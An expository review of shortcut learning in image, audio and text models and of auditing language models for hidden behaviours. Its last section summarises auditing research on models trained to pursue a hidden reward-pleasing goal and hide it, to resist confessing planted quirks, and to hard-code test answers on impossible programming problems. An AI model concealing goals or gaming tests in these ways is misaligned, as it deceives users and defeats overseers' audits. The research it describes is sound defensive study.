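Clark and colleagues argue that people have taken two observations about the horse photographs, that the tag is bright on the map and that it predicts the class, and combined them into a story about what maps can reveal. Their results make the map much weaker evidence that the classifier used the tag than it seemed, because bright text on a darker background might have appeared on the map even if the classifier had ignored it.

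A comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues counts against this reading. They had maps of the same photograph for two classifiers, and only the map for the classifier that relied on the tag was bright in that corner. If the maps had reflected only what stood out in the picture, both should have highlighted the tag. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers had different designs, which the mapping methods handle differently. Still, some of the information in those maps must have come from the classifiers.

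The case for reliance rests on the cut-and-paste tests anyway, and a rough calculation shows how much more they are worth than the maps. For any result,

odds of reliance afterward = odds before × P(result | reliant) / P(result | normal).

Suppose that one model in ten relies on a tag, and that maps highlight the tag for 90% of reliant models and 80% of normal ones. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in both experiments. A highlighted tag then raises the probability that a model relies on the tag from 10% to 11%. Another test is to paste the tag into a picture and see whether the model's answer changes to the tag's class. Under the thresholds of Adebayo and colleagues, this happens more than 85% of the time for a reliant model and less than 10% for a normal one. One changed answer raises the probability from 10% to at least 49%, and a second raises it to at least 89%.

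The map showed the researchers where to cut. This is useful when a picture has thousands of pixels, even if the map is sometimes wrong. If maps highlight everything that stands out, people will waste some effort testing harmless features. They will still find the shortcuts that stand out, but they may miss less noticeable ones.

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), the researchers first found the internal filters that responded to a watermark in pictures of safes, then switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another. The model could still use other features to recognise a safe in pictures without the watermark, which an attribution map alone could not have shown.

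### Information that people cannot see in the maps

Cardozo and colleagues replied to the 2022 study by asking separately whether an explanation contains information about a hidden cue and whether a person can see it. To answer the first question, they replaced the person with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue.

For each cue, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal ones, all on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on 70 models of each kind to use a model's explanations to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the other 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy in this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

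The idea comes from information theory. Let P be the distribution of explanations from reliant models and Q the distribution from normal ones. The lowest average loss that a classifier can achieve, measured in bits, is

1 − D_JS(P, Q),

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In practice the classifiers fell short of this ideal, which is why the researchers reported accuracy instead.

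The cues were a small square, a vertical stripe, and random noise added to every pixel. The table shows the scores for maps made with integrated gradients. The "unrelated" columns cover only pictures without the cue, from classes the cue had never marked.

| Cue | Flat shapes, all pictures | Flat shapes, unrelated | 3D shapes, all pictures | 3D shapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
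| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was almost always right, even when the picture had nothing to do with the cue. The researchers say these maps show nothing obvious that a person could use. If they are right, the unwarned participants in the 2022 study may have failed because people are bad at reading such maps, even if the maps contained the answer.

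This does support the hopeful view, but the method is not yet a useful audit. It needs dozens of example models that rely on the cue, so whoever builds the classifier must already know what the cue is. The experiments don't show whether a classifier trained on squares would recognise a model that relied on something else. The classifier may also have learned to detect some other trace of the altered training data. The pictures were also toy examples, and scores were much lower on one set of shapes than on the other.

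A related approach is to compare several models on the same picture. The picture's bright and sharp-edged parts don't change, so any difference between the maps should come mostly from the models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests whether the rankings differ across sets of three models. Such a comparison might pick up the small but consistent difference between confounded and balanced models that Clark and colleagues found. But it requires suitable models to compare with, and someone who doesn't know the cue may struggle to train a model that avoids it.

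### Research since the watermark study

The February preprint seems to have drawn no direct reply, and researchers still disagree about how well current methods detect shortcuts. Schnake and colleagues describe detecting them by attribution as "well established". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current methods. It discusses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. These autoencoders have shown promise with small or corrupted data sets, particularly when the spurious cue is simple, but they often fail on data unlike the training data.

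Two papers from later in the year report more encouraging results for particular methods. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests its method on classifiers trained with a shortcut at eleven strengths, from 0% to 100%. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, the method gave less importance to the real concepts in the picture. The correlation was 0.85 for photographs of faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. The explanations matched the classifiers' reliance better than in the watermark study, although the evidence comes from the people who designed the method.

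*AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on plant diseases, uses Grad-CAM, a popular method that neither of the two critical studies tested. When the researchers randomised the last part of the network, the maps became almost uniform, whereas an edge detector would have kept tracing the leaves. This shows that the maps depended on what the network had learned, but not that they track reliance on a cue. In the watermark study, the maps also differed somewhat between models, but they still highlighted the watermark every time.

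Other researchers have started to build the necessary checks into their experiments. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) compares maps of mammograms with a filter that marks small conspicuous spots without using any classifier. If a map does no better than the filter, the picture alone may explain it. The paper also measures whether the classifier uses the lesion:

lesion reliance = drop from filling in the lesion − average drop from filling in other regions,

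where each drop is the fall in the classifier's score, and the other regions have the same shape as the lesion. The subtraction matters because filling in any part of a picture may lower the score a little.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results of interventions can depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the score for the predicted class or the correct one. For example, covering a tag with a black rectangle may change the network's answer because its training images had no black rectangles there. The horse study is less open to this objection because it tested both removing the tag and adding it. Image damage from removing the tag would not explain why the network classified a car as a horse when the tag was pasted in.

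### Which of the three conditions matters?

The most direct evidence is on suspicion, which Adebayo and colleagues varied deliberately. When users had concept scores, a warning lowered the shortcut-reliant model's median rating from 3 to 2, but it made no difference when they had maps or training pictures. A warning therefore helps most when the method requires the user to say what to look for.

But suspicion cannot be strictly necessary, since clustering the maps led researchers to the padding around the aeroplanes, which nobody had suspected. The 2022 study did not test clustering or any form of relevance propagation. For unknown cues, its measure was also based on the user seeing only pictures without the cue, which is sometimes too pessimistic. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so someone who looked at ten of them at random would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing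 it at least once. If a cue appears in only 1% of pictures, the chance is about 10%. Clustering helps with rare cues because the computer goes through every picture. But it may also produce false leads, since a watermark that stands out in every model's maps could form a cluster even for a model that ignores it.

Researchers have also tried to automate the search for suspicious cues. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. *UNMASK* (2026) tests models that classify text. It starts from a list of candidate features and looks for texts where a feature is present but the label it usually goes with is wrong. If the model still gives that label more often than it does when the feature is absent, the feature goes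 on to a second test with altered texts. For example, if a model labels 30% of negative film reviews as positive when they mention a famous director, and 10% when they do not, the director's name would be worth testing. A program can check thousands of candidates this way, but only those on the list.

Visibility also matters, at least for the methods in the 2022 study. The maps and concept scores picked out the tag and the stripe but did badly on the blur, although someone who knew about the blur could have described it easily. But whether people can see a cue may matter less than whether they can perceive it at all. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to speech recordings so that a model would use them to recognise emotions. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and a listener could then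 have recognised the sound. The explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance. The researchers think the cough affected this model a little because its training data contained so few. The watermark study found the same kind of false alarm in models trained without watermarks.

There is much less evidence on whether detection depended on a cue having a location, because nearly all the planted cues had one. The exceptions are the noise on every pixel and the changes in lightness. A trained classifier could detect reliance on the noise from the maps, but it had learned from other models that relied on the same noise. In the lightness study, most of the methods failed even though Clark and colleagues helped them considerably by measuring the importance of lightness separately. An ordinary map adds the channels together and shows only where the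 importance lies, so it could not have distinguished a model that used the overall brightness from one that used many small details across the picture.

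## Cues that experts can neither name nor locate

The best-known real example of a cue that experts cannot locate comes from medical imaging. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) showed that ordinary neural networks can predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient identifies as Black, White or Asian. Radiologists generally believe that people cannot do this, and the researchers did not find out how the networks did it. This worried them because earlier studies had shown that diagnostic networks make different errors for different racial groups. If such a network relied on race, a radiologist could not detect this by looking at the same X-ray.

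### Race in chest X-rays

The team trained networks on each of three large collections of chest X-rays, from Stanford, Emory and a Boston hospital, and tested them on the other two. They used AUC, the measure from the watermark study, where 0.5 is chance, to score how well each network told one racial group from the others. The networks scored 0.96 to 0.98 for Black patients and 0.89 to 0.97 for Asian and White patients. In the peer-reviewed version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the range for all three groups was 0.91 to 0.98. Networks could also tell Black from White patients in mammograms (0.81) and in chest CT scans from other hospitals (0.87 and 0.90).

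The networks may have recognised characteristics that differ on average between the groups, such as body build or disease. To test this, the researchers tried to predict race from those characteristics alone.

| Input to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
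| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |

Bone density did not explain it either. When the researchers cut off the brightest part of the range, which removes much of the detail in bone, the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. A result in the 2022 version fits less well, since a network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease scored only 0.75. The main text does not discuss why. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the cause may be a smaller training set, but disease may also matter more than the labels indicate.

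The researchers then tried to locate the cue in the image. They divided the X-rays into nine squares and trained a new network with one square blanked out. The AUC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 regardless of which square was missing. They also trained networks on one square at a time. The bottom middle square gave an AUC of 0.60, but each square in the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88. Five radiologists studied attribution maps and saw no pattern in them. When the researchers covered the areas that the maps highlighted, the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.79, which is still far above chance.

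Filtering the pictures by frequency did not isolate the cue either. Networks could learn to recognise race from low frequencies, which carry a picture's broad shapes, or from high frequencies, which carry its fine detail. Some of the filtered pictures contained so little structure that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Even with pictures shrunk to four pixels by four, networks reached an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66.

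In the experiments with squares and frequencies, a new network learned from each set of altered pictures. The results therefore show where information about race exists, but a network trained on whole X-rays may use only part of it. They also show why blanking out one square is a poor way to search for a cue that appears in many places, since a network can still find the cue in the remaining squares.

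Researchers have since found part of an explanation. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that how an X-ray is taken affects how well networks recognise race, and that mitigating this effect makes networks less biased in how often they call ill patients healthy. Gichoya and colleagues found that performance held up when all the images came from one type of equipment or one hospital location. The two findings are compatible because an operator can choose different settings for different patients on the same machine.

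The pattern in the pixels may have no name, but the researchers could look for it because race is a named category, they thought to check for it, and they had the patients' self-reported race to compare with. This method would not have found a proxy that matched nothing in the hospital's records.

### Encoding a cue and using it

None of this shows that a network trained to detect disease uses information about race. To test whether it does, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to recognise race, keeping the rest frozen. The network reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White and 0.80 for Asian. They concluded that disease detectors probably learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The 2022 version omits this experiment from its main text and tables, but still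 says that such models appear to use their ability to recognise race.

The conclusion doesn't follow, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. In a network of this kind, the last layer turns a list of features h into a score for a disease:

score = w · h,

where w holds the weight of each feature. Suppose that, with disease held constant, the features of two racial groups differ on average by v. The average difference between their disease scores is then

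w · v.

In a network with two features and v = (0, 3), a new last layer can easily recognise race from the second feature. If the disease layer has weights w = (2, 0), the difference in scores is 0 and the network ignores race. If w = (2, 0.5), the difference is 1.5. The frozen-network test gives the same result in both cases because it discards w, the only thing that differs between them.

Glocker and colleagues then ran the test on networks that could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. The table gives the range of AUCs for race across the three groups on the Stanford X-rays.

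| Training before the new last layer | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no medical images | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| None (random weights) | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The network trained on everyday photographs and no X-rays did about as well as the disease detectors. A high score on this test shows that X-rays contain information about race and that general-purpose features preserve it. A score near chance would be more informative, because a last layer cannot use information that the features do not contain.

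The same team also looked for signs that the network used race to detect disease. When they trained it on disease, sex and race together, it detected disease about as well as before. In its feature space, the directions that best separated the racial groups mostly differed from those that separated the sick from the healthy. The team also built test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. On the original Stanford test set, with one threshold for everybody, the network wrongly cleared Black patients more often than others. This difference disappeared on the balanced set, so it probably came from the mix of patients. But the network was still worse at detecting pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in Black patients.

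Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease detectors used race, but warned that their methods could miss a weak effect. Systematic errors in the diagnoses that the network learned from could also explain the gap for pleural effusion. A later study, described by MIT News (2024), found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This suggests that they used demographic shortcuts, though a correlation across models could have other causes.

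An intervention would be better evidence. With the horse photographs, researchers pasted the tag into a picture of a car and watched the answer change. They can't do the same with race in an X-ray, because nobody has isolated the visual cue for it. They could instead shift the features inside the network along v and see whether the diagnosis changes. They would need the patients' race to estimate v, but would not need to know which pixels mattered. However, v may also contain real signs of disease that differ between the groups.

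### Cues located in frequencies

Some cues have no fixed place in the picture but do have a place in its frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, developed a way to find them without guessing what they are. For each class of picture, they removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the network's error grew:

importance of a frequency = error without it − error with it.

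They kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for the class, deleted the rest from every test picture, and ran the network again. If the network still recognised the class, those frequencies were enough to identify it. If it also assigned many pictures from other classes to that class, it was probably using those frequencies as a shortcut.

A standard network trained on ten kinds of ImageNet picture recognised 96% of zebras. With only 5% of the frequencies left in the pictures, it still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other pictures "zebra". A second network was trained on pictures with altered textures, a common way to make networks rely more on shape. With only the frequencies for Siamese cats left, it recognised 98% of the cats but also labelled 55% of the other pictures "Siamese cat". So training meant to discourage one kind of shortcut did not prevent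 another. A larger network relied less on the zebra frequencies but had a shortcut for airliners.

People can sometimes name what is left in the filtered pictures, such as a striped texture, even though nobody could have pointed to it in the original. The method removes frequencies one at a time, so, like blanking squares, it can miss a cue that appears in many places. The information about race in X-rays appears in so many frequency bands that this method might rank all of them as unimportant.

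### Detecting a cue by removing the real signal

The search for race in X-rays shows that researchers can detect a cue without being able to locate or name it. Detecting a cue means establishing that something other than the intended signal predicts the answer. Locating it means finding which part of the input carries it, and naming it means describing it in words. Pfungst detected that Hans depended on people well before he could say what they were doing.

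The simplest way to detect an unknown cue is to remove the intended signal and see whether the model still performs well. If it does, that is alarming even when nobody knows what the cue is. A network that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays, for example, should fail when the lungs are hidden. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites a study by Haynes and colleagues in which hiding the lungs made no difference to some models. It also cites Liu and colleagues, who detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of a well-known set of recordings.

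Jouaiti and Ma tried the same thing on five sets of recordings that researchers use to develop speech tests for illness. They removed the speech with a voice-detection program and joined the remaining silence. They trained classifiers on the voices of about 80% of the speakers and tested them on the rest, once with the full recordings, once with only the silence and once with only the first second. The fifth set contains only people who stutter, so there the classifier had to predict where each recording was made. The table gives F1 scores, averaged across classes and weighted by class size, for one of three methods of turning sound into features.

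| Recordings | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only | First second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Depression (DAIC-WOZ) | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Parkinson's (Neurovoz) | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Parkinson's (MDVR-KCL) | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Recording site (UCLASS) | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Classifiers detected dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, slightly better from silence than from speech. In a related test, Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness mattered most. Loudness was a plausible shortcut because it can depend on the microphone and on how far away the speaker sat. But when they adjusted all the recordings to the same overall loudness, the score on silence was still 0.92, so "loudness" was the wrong name for the cue, or at least an incomplete one.

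The individual numbers deserve caution. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is three people, and a classifier could do well by luck. In the depression recordings, 209 of the 275 people are not depressed. A classifier that called everyone healthy would be right 76% of the time and would have an F1 score of

0.76 × (2 × 0.76) / (1 + 0.76) ≈ 0.66.

Silence and the full recordings both scored 0.74, which is not far above this. One of the Parkinson's sets in the table, MDVR-KCL, is a counterexample, since its score collapsed without speech. But with another set of features and some noise reduction, silence from the same recordings scored 0.87. The small number of speakers probably explains part of this difference.

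The first-second test is also harder to interpret than it looks. The first second contained no speech in 85% of TORGO recordings but only 10% of Neurovoz recordings, so a good score on Neurovoz may come from the voice. Silence may also carry signs of illness, because breathing is audible in pauses. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not shown where the cues come from, or that the cues explain all of the results on full recordings.

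Again, a cue can be available without a model using it. These classifiers learned from silence, so the results show that silence can predict the diagnosis in some collections, but a classifier trained on speech might ignore it. Testing this requires removing the silence from a finished model's input without retraining the model. Even then, one removal may not be enough. Suppose three hypothetical finished models all score 90% on ordinary X-rays, where random guessing would score 50%.

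| What the model uses | Lungs hidden | Everything but the lungs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs only | 50% | 90% |
| Background only | 90% | 50% |
| Either, whichever is available | 90% | 90% |

Hiding the lungs shows that the second and third models don't need to see them, but only hiding the background distinguishes the two models. With real models, a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than accuracy that stays high, because blanking out part of the image may itself disrupt the model's predictions.

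The tester can run all these tests without naming the cue, but must know where the intended signal is. This is fairly easy for speech disorders and lung disease, because speech has a beginning and an end and the lungs have an outline. It is much harder for a model that judges whether an essay is well argued, because the quality of the argument is spread through the whole text and removing it would leave no essay to test.

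### A valid cue that people cannot see

Some people would object that a cue isn't spurious merely because experts cannot see it. Glocker and colleagues mention, for example, networks that predict blood pressure and smoking status from photographs of the retina, which nobody had known to be possible. Another network predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays and helped account for previously unexplained racial differences in pain. If researchers had rejected these networks because no radiologist could name the cue, they would have thrown away real discoveries.

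Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the objection experimental support in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They changed ordinary photographs very slightly so that a trained network classified each one as some other class, chosen at random. The network might now classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, while a person would still see a dog. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network on many such pictures. The labels looked like nonsense to a person, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Nothing a person could see in the training pictures gave information about the labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny changes. These changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur with cats in ordinary photographs.

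This shows that an invisible feature can be predictive, but not what kind of thing it is. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, Buckner (2020) asks whether such features are real patterns in the world or artefacts of the way networks process data. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because an artefact can also carry information about the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is an artefact because there was no bright ring in the scene, but it carries information about where the sun was. Someone who understands how lenses work can use that information safely, while someone who doesn't may be misled when they change cameras.

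One practical reply to the objection is to check whether the link between cue and label still holds after a distribution shift. The networks that recognise race do well on this test, because they worked at hospitals outside their training data, so whatever they detect is not a quirk of one hospital. But a disease detector that used race would also depend on the link between race and disease, which is less stable. In the Stanford X-rays that Glocker and colleagues used, 9% of scans from Asian patients and 8% of those from White patients showed no disease. In the Boston X-rays the figures were 29% and 31%. A detector that learned at Stanford to treat signs of Asian identity as slight evidence of health would be wrong to do so in Boston, where they are slight evidence of disease. The effect is small, but it shows that a cue can be a reliable sign of one thing, such as race, and an unreliable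 sign of what the designers care about, such as disease.

Surviving a shift is only good evidence if the shift could have broken the link. Wang and colleagues tested their networks on drawings, toys, sculptures and other unusual pictures of related things, such as tabby cats in place of Siamese. When they kept only the frequencies for Siamese cats, the network trained on altered textures accepted 93% of the tabbies. It also accepted 74% of everything else. The shortcut had survived the change of style, and someone who looked only at the cats might have taken this for an understanding of cats. (Their test of the opposite case is less convincing. They counted it as an error when a network did not call a horse a zebra, but stripes are a sensible way to tell the two apart.)

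When testers don't know the cue, they can't choose a shift that separates it from the concept, as they can with the coin in CoinRun. They can only try many different shifts and hope that one separates the two. New hospitals, machines and groups of patients are a reasonable start, because they differ in many ways that nobody has thought to list. If the score does not drop on any of them, the cue may be valid, or all the hospitals may share the practice that makes it predictive.

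## Do audits of language models find more than nameable behaviours?

An audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a trained model. Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can answer an auditor's questions, so in principle it could describe a cue that can't be located in an image. But it may be unable to report why it answers as it does, and it may have learned to hide what it could report. Auditors usually combine conversation with other tools.

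Researchers measure how well audits work by playing auditing games. One group trains a model to have an unwanted behaviour, and a second group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study. As in the experiments with planted hospital tags, the advantage is that the first group knows the right answer and can check the auditors' findings against it.

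### A model trained to please its grader

Much of the later work builds on an auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal of giving whatever answers a reward model would score highly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences said to be shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. This is deliberate concept substitution,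 because a user would take the chocolate as a sincere attempt at a good recipe.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden goal. One of their techniques, mentioned in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), was to inspect the features that sparse autoencoders found in the model's activations. Another was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model may have learned to keep a secret only in its own role.

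Later versions of the game show that success can depend heavily on the training data. In 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play repeatedly without remembering the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on a collection that left those documents out. When the researchers ran the game with newer agents, a plain search of the early training data worked well, because a query like "reward model" turned up the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse, since they mostly looked in the later stages.

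An auditor can therefore succeed in this game by finding a document that describes the behaviour. A shortcut that arises by accident usually has no such document. The horse photographs, for example, did not come with an article about copyright tags.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of model organisms to compare auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, with one behaviour per copy. For each behaviour, they trained two copies on sample conversations that displayed it and two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Because the models often revealed their behaviour when asked, the researchers trained one copy in each pair to imitate answers that did not reveal it. They trained the other with a stricter method that also penalised answers that did. This produced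 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a long investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run was a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched the behaviour planted in the model. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
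|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning that they use only a model's inputs and outputs. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the format of a conversation. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor has chosen. All three tools helped when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results, but none helped when the agent had to write its own prompts. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

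White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activations, had small and uneven effects. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models that learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty was particularly harmful because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

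Some useful cases are not visible in the averages. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the model had to write user messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then knew what to test.

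In other cases the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model became peppier as a conversation went on. The transcripts contained direct descriptions of this, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. These cases show that an auditor can fail to think of a behaviour even when it is easy to describe.

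Each of the 14 behaviours fits in one sentence, and the judge counted a run as a success only if a guess matched the planted behaviour. An agent that found a real but unplanted oddity in Llama would have received no credit. This matters for the earlier argument about a skewed record, because the benchmark estimates only how often auditors find nameable behaviours.

Even for nameable behaviours, a real audit would be harder than the benchmark. If an agent finds a behaviour in 1 run out of 16, then 16 runs have a 64% chance (1 − (15/16)¹⁶) of finding it at least once. But those runs also produce 160 guesses, and someone auditing a real model has no list of planted behaviours to check them against.

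### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

A behaviour may also be easy to read in a model's activations only because of how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that average success varied with the training method, from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. But they didn't make sure that all versions displayed the behaviour equally often, and a behaviour that appears more often is easier to find.

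Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They made 61 small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions displayed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference version. They then made 96 more models by distillation, which meant training clean models of a different design on transcripts written either by these models or by models that had only been instructed to act out the quirk.

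The researchers looked for the quirks with four white-box tools, mostly while the models handled text unrelated to the quirk. An auditor who doesn't suspect a trigger would also be working with unrelated text, like an engineer who sees only X-rays without the hospital tag. One tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another was the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a network into the words they would favour if the network stopped there.

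Models with the same quirk, displayed about equally often, differed greatly in how easily these tools revealed it. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk, tool or model design to another. The main exception was a method that mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards, which often made the quirk harder to read. Distilled models were generally much harder to read than the others. (The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders but found little valid signal in them.)

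Success on a model organism therefore depends partly on how it was trained. This matters for shortcuts because a model learns them from the same data as everything else, not in a separate round of narrow training. The training method that most resembled this was often among the hardest for the auditing tools. The experiment used trivial quirks in models with about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown.

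Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that planting a behaviour can also damage the model, and that results from a damaged model may not apply to a healthy one. They propose that a model organism should display the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise, keep its general abilities, and have writing and activations that look like the original model's. In one published collection they tested, the models kept about 86% of the original's score for chat quality and 47% of its score for natural-looking reasoning.

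One of their remedies is to blend the trained model back into the original. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training has planted the behaviour, the blended model has weights

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

With q = 0.7, each weight moves 70% of the way from its original value to its trained one. The hope is that a suitable q keeps most of the behaviour and undoes much of the damage.

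Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, food and submarines. The logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the more realistic training method often made quirks harder to read, because here the models closer to the original were easier to read. Both results could be true, since they concern different kinds of realism, and a correlation over 19 models and one tool is weak evidence. Still, both papers give reasons to doubt that a score on today's model organisms predicts success on an ordinary model, and they leave open whether the score is too high or too low.

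Wang and colleagues' new models are closer to the horse classifier than most earlier ones, because each relies on a spurious cue in medical questions. One leans towards rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, another towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third towards low doses for Asian patients. To check that each model had learned its cue, the researchers compared its answers to questions that differed only in whether the patient had that feature, which is the text equivalent of pasting in the tag. When an AI agent audited these models, its success again varied with how well they had kept their abilities and natural outputs. But sex, age and race are among the first things an auditor of a medical model would test.

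### Behaviours that nobody planted

The obvious alternative to artificial targets is to audit ordinary models, which has had some success. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, including what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Nobody knows how many other unplanted behaviours the agent missed.

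*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check explanations of unplanted behaviours one at a time. Its system, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 answers to each. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviours. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. These edits are input interventions, like the ones on the horse photographs. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each full investigation costs a dollar or two.

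In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than its first value, then adds its second value. For the values 10 and 2, it picks from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for instance as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error.

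This is a Clever Hans case that nobody designed. The intended concept was what the code does, and the proxy was what the names suggest. The two agree in most code, so a model that follows the names will usually be right, and someone reading its correct explanations would assume it had followed the calculation. Other investigations found similarly specific causes. In one, a comedy turned into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When "love" replaced "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

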